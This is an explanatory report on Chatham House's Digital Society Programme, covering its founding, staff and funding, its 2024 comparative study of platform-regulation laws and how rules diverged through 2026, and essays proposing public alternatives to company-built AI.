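# The Digital Society Programme at Chatham House: its origins, people and work on technology governance

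## How the unit began, who runs it and where it sits in Chatham House

The Digital Society Programme is a small research unit at Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London. Its staff study technology governance, meaning the laws, standards, agreements and institutions through which governments and companies steer digital technology. Chatham House set up the unit in 2018 as the Digital Society Initiative, with Marjorie Buchser in charge. Alex Krasodomski directs it today. Its main publications cover the regulation of digital platforms, public alternatives to large companies' technology, and what governments should do in a crisis caused by AI.

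Chatham House is the everyday name of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, which dates from 1920. Its members elect the governing Council, and it has no government subsidy or significant endowment, according to its *Annual Review 2017/18* (2018). Much of its work is bringing people together. It held more than 300 public and private events in the year covered by its *Annual review 2024/25* (2025).

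Many of the private meetings take place under the Chatham House Rule. People who attend may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who spoke, who the speakers work for or who else was there. The Rule turns 100 in 2027, as the present director, Bronwen Maddox, notes in Chatham House's *Annual review 2025/26* (2026). Officials and executives talk more freely on those terms. But outsiders can rarely trace what a private meeting achieved, which matters for a unit that counts such meetings among its main activities.

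Chatham House expresses no opinions of its own. Authors sign their papers and are responsible for the views in them, so a recommendation in one of the unit's papers comes from Krasodomski or whichever colleagues wrote it, not from the institute. This neutrality has limits. Chatham House's *Annual Review 2018/19* lists what the institute's policy work assumes to be valuable, including the rule of law, accountable government and "open, well-regulated markets".

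In the unit's vocabulary, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Middle powers are states with real influence but far less AI capacity than the US or China, such as the UK, Canada and India. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks; the UK now calls its own the AI Security Institute.

### The Initiative under Marjorie Buchser

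Robin Niblett, then the institute's director, said at a public Chatham House discussion on technology and diplomacy in December 2019 that the institute had set up the Initiative "about a year and a half ago", which suggests mid-2018. Researchers in every part of the institute had worked on technology for years. Niblett said the institute created a separate body because technology had become "interwoven with all aspects of policy" and it wanted to capture that in one place.

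The annual reviews fit this date. Niblett's statement for 2017/18, published in July 2018, mentions projects on cyberthreats and on regulating data but not the Initiative. A year later he reported that the Initiative had completed its first year of meetings and outputs.

The rest of the December 2019 discussion gives a good idea of the problem the founders had in mind. Casper Klynge, whom Denmark had sent to Silicon Valley as its ambassador to the technology industry, argued that the big technology companies had become powerful enough to need diplomacy of their own. Microsoft, for example, was pressing countries to consider a "Digital Geneva Convention", the sort of proposal that used to come from states. Niblett was sceptical and asked whether these companies might become ordinary multinationals within a few years, lobbying in Washington and Brussels like everyone else. Klynge thought they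 differed from the oil majors because a company such as Google sells advertising and runs a search engine but also works on healthcare and driverless cars.

Liane Saunders, director of strategy at the British Foreign Office, said governments should talk to companies while products are still in development, because by the time officials see a need to regulate, it is too late to start those conversations. Saunders had recently heard a technology specialist admit that the founders of the early social media platforms had worried more about crime than about manipulation by hostile states. Someone from a government might have raised the danger of manipulation at the outset.

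In the 2018/19 review, Chatham House described the Initiative's purpose as bringing policymakers, technologists and industry leaders together and producing policy recommendations that would help societies benefit from technology. It had three areas of interest: inclusive technology governance, sustainable and equitable growth, and emerging threats and human safety. These areas were broad, and the first year's work was exploratory. The Initiative held "community meetings" in which outsiders advised on its direction and suggested research topics. One, on technology, society and ethics, brought European policymakers together with leading technology companies. Another, held in Menlo Park, California, with the office of the Danish ambassador, dealt with the "splinternet", the possible break-up of the global internet into separate national or regional ones.

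The Initiative was tiny. The staff list in the same review has Buchser as head of "Innovation Partnerships and Digital Society Initiative", so even its head had a second role. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, was an associate fellow and spoke for the Initiative in a London Conference debate on managing technological disruption. A second associate fellow, Jennifer Zhu Scott, was shared with the Asia-Pacific Programme. Buchser and Russell are listed under the director's office rather than a research department. This fits the Initiative's task of helping the other departments with technology, and also suggests that it had not yet become a department itself.

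Few other projects from 2018 to 2022 can be attributed to the unit with certainty. The institute launched a Commission on Democracy and Technology in the Initiative's first year, and members of that commission attended the meeting on ethics, but Niblett announced the commission and the Initiative separately. It is also unclear whether the unit was involved in roundtables on data governance with the Oliver Wyman Forum, an arm of the consulting firm Oliver Wyman. The 2018/19 review lists the firm as a supporter of research and events across the whole institute and does not connect it to the Initiative. On this evidence, the unit's early work consisted largely of meetings, and the same review credits it with no research paper.

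Before taking the job, according to Chatham House's *Marjorie Buchser*, Buchser worked at the World Economic Forum in Geneva and New York from 2009 to 2015, running digital innovation projects and a programme for young technology companies. Buchser then spent a year as senior strategist at Purpose, designing campaigns on digital inclusion, climate change and migration. Buchser has degrees from ETH Zurich and the University of Lausanne and advises the Democracy Club, a non-partisan group that uses digital tools to improve democracy. Buchser has since given up the leadership, on a date the biography does not give, and stayed on as a consulting fellow.

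While head of the Initiative, Buchser also belonged to the expert network on AI at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The network's profile page, *Marjorie Buchser*, lists her as an "observer" from a non-governmental organisation and does not describe her duties. The link to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body where technology companies and civil society groups discuss good practice, is weaker still. The Partnership's *Location* page includes Chatham House among its British entries from July 2021 but does not mention Buchser. Neither listing is evidence of influence over the two bodies' recommendations.

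### Alex Krasodomski and the change of name

Krasodomski researched social media at Demos, a London think tank, until June 2022, serving as interim research director and head of its Centre for the Analysis of Social Media. MIT Technology Review's *Alex Krasodomski*, a speaker's biography from 2024, mentions more than a dozen major reports from those years on election integrity, content moderation and digital regulation. Chatham House's *Alex Krasodomski* records that Krasodomski also led the Good Web Project, is a fellow of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, and co-founded an AI start-up, CASM Technology. Few people at foreign policy institutes have, like Krasodomski, helped to build the kind of product they write about.

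In 2024 Krasodomski was a senior research associate in the Initiative, working on how to sustain open-source software and on digital public infrastructure (shared systems, such as those for identity, payments and data exchange, that public and private services run on). Krasodomski had first studied the harm that existing platforms do, before moving on to what else a society could build. That work carried over into the director's job, as the current biography mentions "routes to market for public technology".

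The Initiative became the Programme sometime between November 2024 and October 2025. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) was published under the old name in June 2024. Chatham House's *2025-2026 International Strategy Forum Academy Fellowship recruitment guideline topics* (2024), a list of research questions for visiting fellows, still used that name in November. On 2 October 2025 Krasodomski opened a discussion at Chatham House as "Director of the Digital Society Programme" (Chatham House, 2025). The exact date of the change and the reason for it are unclear. The unit's web page, Chatham House's *Digital Society Programme*, gives neither, and its address still contains the old name. Buchser's biography uses the Programme in the heading and the Initiative in the first line.

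What changed besides the name? The leadership did, though whether Krasodomski's promotion came with the renaming or before it is also unclear. The subject had already moved. The fellowship topics of November 2024, under the old name, contain four sets of questions:

- how countries with different resources could develop sovereign AI, meaning AI capability under their own control, and how middle powers could do so while still depending on the leading AI states;
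- how countries can protect critical digital infrastructure and platforms from hostile AI agents;
- how the different ways in which states develop AI affect the chances of agreeing on common safety and security standards;
- what institutions and checks would let governments control AI through the supply of advanced chips, an approach known as compute governance.

Everything on this list concerns geopolitics. The equivalent list from two and a half years earlier, in Chatham House's *2022-2023 International Strategy Forum QEII Academy Fellowship recruitment guideline topics* (2022), does not name the unit but covers its field in a different tone. Its topics include which uses of AI might manipulate voters, how regulators could act before harm occurs, and what counts as a digital public good, but not rivalry between states. If the two lists are comparable, the shift towards state power and national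 capacity came between 2022 and 2024, and the new name followed it.

### Mandate and staff

Chatham House says on the unit's page that digital technology is reshaping societies while governance lags behind. It blames rigid institutions, short-sighted policymaking and a lack of resources. It adds that private companies increasingly set the agenda and that states have diverged in technical capacity, leadership and values. The Programme says it aims to respond by starting conversations between "old and emergent centres of technology power", meaning governments and companies.

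It does this in three ways. The staff connect people who work on technology around the world and give them room for candid discussion; they research technology, geopolitics and governance; and they promote work on digital societies in the rest of Chatham House. The third continues from 2018, when the Initiative existed mainly to help the other departments. The page also lists seven research areas. Four are AI governance, disinformation, digital public infrastructure, and the security and handling of data. The other three concern who takes part: how states compete and cooperate over the rules for technology, what role companies play, and how inclusive the technology and the policies on it are.

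That is a broad remit for so few people. *Chatham House Research Associate* (Ogar, 2026) reproduces a job advertisement from August 2026 that describes the Programme's work more narrowly and probably more accurately. It says the Programme studies the geopolitics and political economy of emerging technology, and asks what minimum of digital infrastructure states and companies must build to have "agency in the 21st century". This is close to digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control the technology, data and online services its society depends on, although the advertisement also includes companies.

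In June 2026 Chatham House listed seven posts in the unit: a director, a research fellow, a research associate, a consulting fellow, an associate fellow, an Academy associate and an International Strategy Forum Academy fellow. The first three look like the core. Consulting and associate fellows are usually outside experts with looser ties to the institute, and the Academy is its mid-career fellowship scheme.

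Isabella Wilkinson, the research fellow, works on disinformation and the geopolitics of technology governance, especially AI governance. Chatham House's *Isabella Wilkinson* also lists a doctorate in progress at Oxford on why AI companies do or do not act together in global governance. Rowan Wilkinson, the research associate, supports work on digital public infrastructure, the information space, technology sovereignty and AI governance. Rowan Wilkinson came from the UN and international aid organisations, and had earlier studied electronic cash transfers in aid and the use of technology against extremism, according to Chatham House's *Rowan Wilkinson*. Together with Krasodomski's years of work on social media, this gives the team more experience of platforms, security and development than of machine learning.

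The unit has been trying to add technical skill. In its *Research Associate* notice for the August 2026 vacancy, Chatham House asked for "outstanding fluency" in using emerging technologies for policy research. The post was permanent and paid £38,000 a year. The fuller version of the advertisement included presenting findings through "sophisticated coding and data visualisation" among the skills sought. It also listed supporting a senior research fellow as part of the job, a title missing from the June list. Either the unit had promoted someone over the summer or it was hiring at that level too.

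### Neighbours and money

Chatham House's International Security Programme, formerly a department, was working on technology policy three years before the Initiative began in 2018, so the description of the unit as the institute's first research programme on technology policy needs qualifying. The programme's research director, Patricia Lewis, co-edited the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, which the institute and the publisher Routledge launched in July 2015. *Connecting the digital divides* (2015), which announced the launch, listed the journal's subjects as cybersecurity, online privacy, surveillance and internet access, and described the larger problem as how to govern the global internet.

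The security researchers continued their work in the Initiative's first year, when they examined the cybercrime laws of six Gulf states and found that most gave cause for concern under international human rights standards. In December 2019, the month Niblett described the Initiative to the public, they published a paper on a subject the unit now covers. In *AI-driven Personalization in Digital Media*, Ignatidou (2019) examined how news organisations were adopting the machine-learning methods that social media companies use to choose what each person sees. Ignatidou argued that this was happening without proper regulation or oversight and that voluntary codes of ethics would not be enough. Ignatidou wanted media regulators to learn to investigate such systems themselves and to impose proportionate sanctions when someone used them for malign ends. The unit later made platform regulation the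 subject of one of its own main papers.

So the claim to be first holds only in a narrow sense. The Initiative may well have been the first body at Chatham House devoted entirely to technology, across every field of policy. But the security researchers had already studied technology policy through their work on cyberattacks, crime and conflict, and Niblett did not present the Initiative in 2019 as the first to research it.

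The division of labour is still loose. Chatham House lists experts on technology governance in its Europe, Africa, International Security, and Global Economy and Finance programmes as well as in the unit. Digital Watch's *Chatham House* entry, in a directory of digital policy organisations, names both the International Security Programme and the Initiative as carrying out the institute's technology research. People also move between these teams. Before joining the unit, Isabella Wilkinson was a research associate in the International Security Programme, where she covered cybersecurity and cybercrime, and a member of the journal's editorial team.

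The Programme's place in the formal hierarchy is harder to tell. Maddox's statement for 2025/26 names the Global Governance and Security Centre, the Environment and Society Centre and the Global Economy and Finance Programme, and lists AI and cyber among the subjects they together cover, but does not mention the Digital Society Programme. The technology page of the 2024/25 review also omits the Programme, though it promotes the AI essays that Krasodomski edited. On that page Chatham House credits the whole institute with events at the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and with meetings on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The unit very probably did some of this work, since its research questions at the time included AI for middle powers, one of the themes on the page. But the annual reviews are written to promote the institute and do not reliably show which unit did what.

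In 2018/19 Chatham House had an income of about £16.4 million, some £10 million of it for research. Research funding from private foundations made up 22 per cent of total income, with 16 per cent from companies, 12 per cent from British government departments, and 10 per cent from foreign governments and international organisations. The institute ended the year in deficit, and its number of permanent research staff fell for the first time in many years, which may help to explain why the Initiative started so small.

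That year, Chatham House listed Microsoft, Huawei and DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research group at Google's AI laboratory, as supporters of research or events, and Google and Apple as corporate members. The institute therefore takes money from the kind of companies whose power is the unit's central subject. However, it did not mention the Initiative in any of these entries, and a membership fee does not prove that a company influenced a paper. The unit also has to help raise its own funds. The research associate it advertised for in 2026 was to look for donors, draft funding applications and prepare budgets alongside the research.

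## The 2024 paper on regulating digital platforms

In January 2024 the unit, still called the Digital Society Initiative, published its main study of platform regulation, meaning the rules that govern online services such as social media, search and messaging. In *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation*, Afina, Buchser and colleagues (2024) begin by noting that people use a nearly global internet, largely through a few American and Chinese companies, while each government writes its own rules for those companies. Some governments want to protect users from harm, while others resent losing control over what citizens read. The authors feared that conflicts between these rules would gradually divide the internet along national lines.

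Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights and technology, co-produced the paper and supplied data and analysis. The paper also credits Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, with supporting the project, but doesn't give an amount. Meta had a stake in the subject, and one argument the paper makes for coordination between states is that it would reduce companies' compliance costs. But the paper doesn't simply promote Meta's interests, since it also praises the EU's Digital Services Act, a law that imposes heavy duties on the company.

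### How the authors compared the laws

The researchers first collected 137 laws and proposals from 95 jurisdictions, as they stood in October 2022. They were looking for rules on content moderation, which is how platforms decide what users may post and what to remove. They dropped 82 texts. Some had stalled or were no longer in force, some applied only to broadcasters or internet providers, and 21 only exempted platforms from liability for their users' posts. That left 55 texts from 41 jurisdictions: 35 laws in force and 20 bills or drafts.

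The paper excludes simple exemptions, which rules out Section 230, the American provision that shields platforms from liability. As a result, the comparison omits the United States, where most of the big platforms are based.

The researchers answered 29 yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it provides for an independent regulator. They then scored every pair by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions on which both laws get a "yes" divided by the number on which at least one does. If one law has 12 yeses and another has 10, and they share 8, the score is 8/14, or about 0.57. Software turned the scores into a map with similar laws close together. The researchers identified five approaches from this map after consulting experts. A law can belong to several approaches or to none.

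| Approach | Regimes | Typical features | Examples, with Freedom House score for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict custody | 10 | Prison for platform employees over moderation failures; often covers legal content | Syria (1), Tanzania (34), Singapore (47), New Zealand (99) |
| Independent regulation | 9 | A regulator separate from government, with limits on its powers to protect free expression | UK (93), Australia (95), Canada (98) |
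| User rights and capacities | 17 | Complaints, appeals and transparency reports; fines rather than prison | Russia (19), India (66), Germany (94) |
| Extensive platform monitoring | 5 | Platforms must search for banned content themselves | Belarus (8), China (9), Nigeria (43) |
| Data localisation | 5 | Platforms must store users' data in the country; no independent regulator | Vietnam (19), Turkey (32), Pakistan (37) |

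The paper describes a range from limited, independent regulation in Canada to much firmer regimes meant to preserve social order, such as Belarus's. The Canadian example was only a 2021 proposal, while Belarus had a law in force, with penalties for sharing obscene words as well as illegal material.

Governments agreed most on removing individual posts. Of the 55 texts, 76 per cent required platforms to take down prohibited content once notified of it, and 71 per cent imposed fines. Just over half (51 per cent) also covered legal content that the state considers harmful. Far fewer dealt with how platforms work. Only 16 per cent required an independent audit and 4 per cent required regular reports on advertising revenue, although advertising strongly influences how platforms are designed. Independent authorities enforced 29 per cent of the regimes, and 22 per cent made employees liable to imprisonment.

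The paper also compares the groups with the scores, from 0 to 100, that the American organisation Freedom House gives countries for political rights and civil liberties. Stricter rules tended to come from less free countries, while independent regulators tended to be in freer ones. The paper calls the link between freedom and independent regulators a strong correlation but gives no coefficient.

The exceptions show a weakness in the method. New Zealand shares a group with Syria because it can imprison people who defy a court order to remove content they host. Russia is in the user rights group because its law provides for the right procedures on paper. The researchers examined only the texts, not how governments enforced them, and counted a draft the same as a law in force. They acknowledge these limits and call the five approaches "primarily illustrative". The percentages are best read as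 a record of what legislators had written by late 2022, and they show little about what users experienced.

### One joke under three regimes

Tanzania's online content rules prohibit ridicule of the country or its flag. If a platform fails to comply, its employees risk prison. Like the other laws in the strict custody group, the rules do not require platforms to offer users an appeal. If someone posted a joke mocking the flag, an employee in Dar es Salaam would have a strong incentive to delete it at once.

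In the EU the joke would normally stay up. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content after someone notifies them of it, so the outcome would depend on whether the joke broke EU law or a member state's law. If the platform removed it anyway under its own terms of service, the user would have a right to redress. The penalty for breaking the Act falls on the company rather than its staff and can reach 6 per cent of its global revenue.

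Chinese platforms have to look for banned material themselves and remove it as soon as it appears, or block it beforehand. The banned categories are vague and range from insulting national heroes to subverting state power. Companies therefore block material when in doubt, using both software and human reviewers, and would probably block the joke before many people saw it. They often require users to register under their real names, so the author would be easy to find.

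A company with a single worldwide rule could comply with Tanzanian and Chinese law only by deleting the joke for Europeans too. Otherwise it would have to show different content in different countries, and in this way differing laws begin to divide the internet even when its cables and protocols stay the same.

### Four possible pathways

Which rules might spread? Afina and colleagues examine four centres of power and expect none of them to win.

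The EU has the strongest claim through the "Brussels effect", in which companies adapt to its rules because the market is so large, and sometimes apply the changes everywhere. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress in 2018 that Facebook would apply its changes for the EU's data protection law worldwide. According to the paper, the Digital Services Act is unlikely to spread as easily. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, and a country that copied the law would lack that supervisory system. The paper also criticises the EU for enforcing its rules too little.

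China's model is an ideal for authoritarian governments, but few could copy it because most lack the money and staff, and American platforms are already entrenched in their countries. China can spread its approach more effectively by selling developing countries complete digital systems with Chinese standards built in. Britain's approach grew out of public anger about online harm and relies heavily on criminal law. Its regulator, Ofcom, might gain influence by publishing detailed guidance early. In the US, California made companies report on their moderation while Florida tried to limit moderation itself, and there was little prospect of a common federal approach, according to the paper. American influence comes from the companies, whose products set the norms wherever people use them.

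The paper predicted that like-minded countries would probably converge to some extent, but that further fragmentation was likely unless governments found new ways to cooperate. It argued that only China had both the will and the means to break away entirely in the near term. The rest of the world would become a "Venn diagram" of overlapping internets built around national languages, cultures and platforms. People would still be able to reach most of it, and governments would control it crudely, by blocking sites or cutting access. This is a milder forecast than the "splinternet" the unit had discussed in California in its first year.

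### Open debate and the case for human rights

The paper reflects a belief that an open internet is good for democracy. Its lead author, Yasmin Afina, had set out this belief a year earlier in *Digital platform regulation* (Afina, 2023), which called platforms a "digital public square" and described the social contract as a negotiation between states, citizens and now platforms. Afina cited allegations that platforms had amplified hatred in Myanmar and Ethiopia, but argued that regulation would probably discourage lawful speech without strong democratic institutions and checks on power.

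In 2023 Afina thought it debatable whether harmonised rules were feasible or even desirable, given how much countries differ. The 2024 paper is more optimistic. It still rejects a single model for every country, but proposes international human rights law as a shared starting point, because that law already binds most states and has definitions regulators can use.

The central tool is a test from Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. A state may restrict expression only if it meets three conditions:

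- a sufficiently clear law sets out the restriction;
- the restriction serves a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals;
- the restriction is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

Afina and colleagues conclude from this that vague bans fail the first condition. They also conclude that proportionality means platforms should have more choices than leaving a post up or taking it down, such as labelling it, showing it to fewer people or pointing readers to other sources. They add that users need a way to challenge decisions, because automated systems make mistakes across billions of posts.

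The obvious objection is that the states with the harshest rules either reject these rights or interpret them differently. A government that bans mockery of its flag will say it is protecting public order, which the treaty lists as a legitimate aim. The paper acknowledges that some states actively avoid rights-based thinking and that China's approach does not comply with human rights frameworks. Only one in five of the texts it covers required platforms to assess risks to human rights. It also concedes that the treaties essentially bind states, not companies, that even sympathetic governments tend to promote free expression above privacy and other rights, and that the US prefers the language of its own constitution.

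The paper responds that human rights are a foundation for coalitions, used alongside criminal law and technical standards, and not a complete solution. This is reasonable, but it narrows the proposal. A coalition of states that already accept the test would be useful but would leave out the governments whose rules most threaten an open internet.

The framework still has some force against unwilling governments where a court can apply it. In July 2022, as Afina noted, the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled that Nigeria's ban on Twitter had violated freedom of expression. In *Bradshaw and Others v United Kingdom* (July 2025), however, the applicants argued that Britain had failed to properly investigate Russian interference in its democracy or protect against it. John-Hopkins (2026), in *Free Elections and “Turning Down the Noise” on Online Platforms*, explains that the European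 Court of Human Rights found no violation and stressed how hard it is to measure the effects of disinformation. No comparable court exists for platform rules worldwide, and states have no single major institution in which to negotiate them.

Six months after the paper, Global Partners Digital returned to the problem in *What would a human rights-based approach to platform regulation look like?* (2024). It warns that governments can use platform regulation to silence dissent, and that well-meant laws can have the same effect when companies delete too much to avoid penalties. It recommends that states use the least restrictive means available, consult widely, require transparency and subject sanctions to judicial review. These recommendations are sensible, but they depend on governments being willing to follow them.

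### Recommendations

The paper's most practical advice is that regulators should build a shared vocabulary from the similar words governments use when they discuss security, harm and the protection of users, and state what values their rules rest on and where they agree. The paper also recommends that they exchange technical expertise and cooperate on designing and enforcing rules, within the limits of national law. It suggests starting with the existing Global Online Safety Regulators Network. None of this needs a treaty, so it is the most likely of the paper's proposals to happen.

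The paper recommends testing laws against human rights treaties and regulating platforms' systems and processes rather than individual posts. It also calls on governments to put more people and money into the bodies that set the internet's technical standards, and to keep those bodies politically neutral. According to the paper, China understands better than other major digital powers that a state gains more control by working within these institutions than against them. Finally, the paper recommends that states jointly fund software that meets shared needs, an idea the unit pursued in its later work on public technology.

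### Platform rules in 2025 and 2026

National rules have continued to diverge, most visibly over children. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. Perrino (2026) reports in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* that by October 2026 more than 60 countries were formally exploring restrictions, but only seven had put bans into effect. The seven differ on the minimum age, the services covered and how companies must check ages. None of the 2024 paper's 29 questions concerns age limits, and its authors admitted that the questions drew more on expertise in free expression than in children's rights.

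Passing a ban also does not ensure that it works. A study of 408 Australian adolescents found that more than 85 per cent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months after the ban began, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). There is also some movement towards common rules. Perrino finds that making services safer by design is more widely preferred than full bans, and describes a proposed EU law that would override the separate plans of the 27 member states.

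The EU has meanwhile addressed the complaint about weak enforcement by issuing fines under the Digital Services Act. The first, in December 2025, was €120 million against X for what the Commission's announcement described as breaches of transparency obligations. Much larger fines followed, including a record €550 million against AliExpress in July 2026 for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). The online marketplace Temu had to produce a plan for reducing illegal listings after a €200 million fine (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*). On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Meta, the paper's sponsor, in breach of the Act over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services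 Act*).

These cases concern transparency, illegal goods and fraud. American officials nevertheless treat the Act as censorship. Vice President JD Vance warned Europe about it in a speech in Munich in February 2025, according to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. Brendan Carr of the US communications regulator called the law "incompatible with America's free speech tradition", as quoted in CSIS's *Does the EU’s Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech?*. In December 2025 the State Department restricted visas for Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and for several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. David Kaye, the former UN expert on whose report Afina and colleagues built their human rights argument, rejects the charge of censorship in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026).

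The dispute then extended to trade. In July 2026 US lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate the Digital Services Act and its companion on competition, the Digital Markets Act, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Days later Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The trigger was a fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. Campbell (2026), in *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*, links the fine to a threat of new tariffs.

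The paper was right that rules would diverge. The picture of overlapping internets fits better than one of sealed national networks, since these disputes are about fines, visas and tariffs, and Europeans can still use American platforms. The paper was less accurate about where the worst conflict would arise. It described China's separate system as the clearest obstacle to global rules and predicted that the US and the EU would keep negotiating, however uneasily. The worst conflict is instead between the US and the EU, which both claim to defend free expression but now disagree about what it means.

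## Public alternatives to company-built technology: two publications of 2024 and 2025

The unit took the platform paper's idea of jointly funded software much further in a June 2024 essay collection on AI and an October 2025 paper on digital public infrastructure. Both argue that governments should build technology as well as regulate it.

The collection began in 2023, when Chatham House asked its network of technology and policy experts for their big questions about AI. Krasodomski and colleagues responded with nine essays, including Krasodomski's introduction. The ten authors include researchers, campaigners, a Swiss ambassador and two Google employees. Google Search also supported the publication, though several of the essays criticize the concentration of AI in a few companies like Google.

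In the foreword, Bronwen Maddox recalls how Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, interviewed Elon Musk around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, an elected leader turning to a businessman for answers. Maddox still sees power in the hands of governments, since India shuts down the internet when it chooses and American export controls affect where companies make advanced chips. But governments often join discussions of new technology too late, or with too few skilled staff, for companies to treat them as equals. Maddox therefore asks what it would take for states and companies to govern technology together.

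The economist Mariana Mazzucato says governments must learn to row the boat before they can steer it. In the introduction, Krasodomski warns that democracies have mostly retreated into writing rules and may leave the design of state-backed AI to authoritarian governments.

### A CERN for AI

Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, assesses a proposal for an AI equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The idea was already circulating among academics and officials. European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford such research alone. The AI equivalent would also pool money and expertise, and some of its supporters want it to study safety rather than build AI systems.

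The body would need its own data centres, and staff to deal with companies and governments. It would also need privileged access to the companies' most advanced models and the data used to train them. CERN offers a template for its funding and governance. CERN's member governments fund it directly, and its status as an intergovernmental organisation protects it from political pressure. Each member sends two delegates to the council, one for the government and one for national science, but has only one vote. The council decides by simple majority.

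Supporters of a public laboratory think companies supply too little of what everyone needs for safety, such as tests of a model's reliability, auditing tools and data for detecting bias. The laboratory could provide these and give researchers a career outside the big companies.

Jones takes the objections seriously. CERN owns the accelerator its scientists use, but the new body probably wouldn't control the most capable AI. It would have to rely on companies to volunteer information they prefer to keep secret, unless the law forced them to share it, as it does in aerospace. Researchers might need to copy a model to design tests, which could let it spread before anyone had tested it properly. They might also learn less than researchers inside the companies. Some dangers appear only when someone uses a system for a particular purpose, and a central laboratory would struggle to foresee them.

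Cost is another difficulty, as more than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to CERN's Large Hadron Collider over a decade. Jones replies that an AI laboratory could grow faster because it can add chips and servers in stages. Jones also argues that CERN's voting rules would help prevent companies or any one state from taking over. Rivalry between the US and China, where most leading AI companies are based, is a harder problem. Jones calls the model credible but accepts that it may prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". The essay contains no budget or list of likely members, so it is better read as an assessment of the idea than as a plan.

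### A British AI Corporation

Brandon Jackson makes a much more specific proposal, that Britain create a "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC. He belongs to the Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers who argue for public investment in AI. Jackson argues that AI won't raise productivity much until people trust it enough to use it widely. In a 2023 poll, 18 per cent of British people trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly.

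Radio posed a similar problem in 1922, when the BBC began. Britain wanted the new industry but disliked the commercial culture around it in America. The early BBC received a share of the price of every radio set sold, so it had to make programmes that people wanted to hear.

Jackson's corporation would have four main features:

- a charter committing it to AI that strengthens fairness, honesty and creativity;
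- about £250 million of public money to start, enough to pay 500 people an average of £100,000 a year for five years;
- preferential access to Britain's new public supercomputers, as long as it kept to its mission;
- an income that came mostly from people using its products, with little continuing state funding.

The corporation would pay museums, archives and similar institutions for their data instead of taking material from the web without permission. It would also compete for government contracts, so that the public owned the resulting software. If a function turned out to make life less fair, it could charge more for that function or switch it off.

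Jackson acknowledges that the British state has a poor record with large computer projects. He cites the Post Office's Horizon system, which Fujitsu supplied, and a health service data contract worth up to £330 million that went to a group led by the American company Palantir. Jackson blames outsourcing, which has left the public sector unable to build things itself, and proposes an independent body that can pay market salaries and has time to "experiment, fail and learn". The proposal is plausible, but a government that buys software badly may not be good at setting up an organisation to make it.

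Money is the bigger weakness. In Jackson's own calculation, salaries take up the whole £250 million, and the biggest AI companies have vastly more to spend. Jackson answers that the corporation should do more than compete with them directly and concentrate on problems that matter to the public. This makes the budget more realistic, but the corporation would still depend on income from users. If people preferred a cheaper or more capable American product, it would have to choose between its mission and its income. The early BBC didn't face that choice, because it had no licensed competitor at home.

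### Open-source AI

Alek Tarkowski, of the European non-profit Open Future, wants to spread control of AI instead of creating one new institution. Open-source developers publish their code so that anyone can use and change it, and Tarkowski points out that AI developed this way. Google and Facebook released the main tools for building machine-learning systems, and Google's engineers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and others then stopped releasing their best models, citing safety, although critics suspected they were protecting their market value.

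Tarkowski sees a few companies' control of a powerful technology as one of the main risks of AI. Building a new model costs too much for most organisations, but adapting an existing one is far cheaper, so open models let small companies, schools and libraries make their own tools. The essay's main example is BLOOM, a language model from 2022 that works in 46 languages. More than 1,000 researchers contributed, and they published the code and documented the training data.

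Tarkowski recommends that governments avoid licensing AI developers, because only large companies could easily comply. Writers and artists should be able to keep their work out of training data, and a levy on AI companies might help fund the culture their models depend on. Tarkowski also wants much more public investment, arguing that public research institutions and supercomputing centres are among the few bodies that can compete with companies on research funding and computing power. Jones is less hopeful and says corporate research has far outpaced what the public sector can do.

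The usual objection to open models is that people can misuse them, since anyone can remove a released model's safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Tarkowski replies that openness lets outsiders find bias and security flaws, that the companies warning about open models profit from restrictions, and that most fears about AI are "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated". Only the first argument is much of an answer, and it is incomplete, because finding flaws doesn't stop a criminal from using the model. The companies may have selfish motives and still be right about the danger, which grows as models become more capable.

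### The other essays and where the contributors disagree

Thomas Schneider explains the Council of Europe's AI convention of May 2024, whose negotiations he chaired. It is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can also join. Kathleen Siminyu describes African communities building AI in their own languages. ChatGPT 3.5 scored zero on a standard measure when a South African laboratory tested it on translation involving Zulu. Arthur Gwagwa warns that imported AI could become a new form of colonialism. He wants African values to help shape global rules, including ubuntu, which stresses harmony and the common good.

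Micaela Mantegna proposes deciding what to automate based on how complex a decision is, how much harm it could do and how fully someone must be able to explain it. She considers film recommendations clearly suitable for automation but says court verdicts should never be left to AI. Lane and King, the two Google employees, call for governments, companies and researchers to set priorities together, using existing laws where they can.

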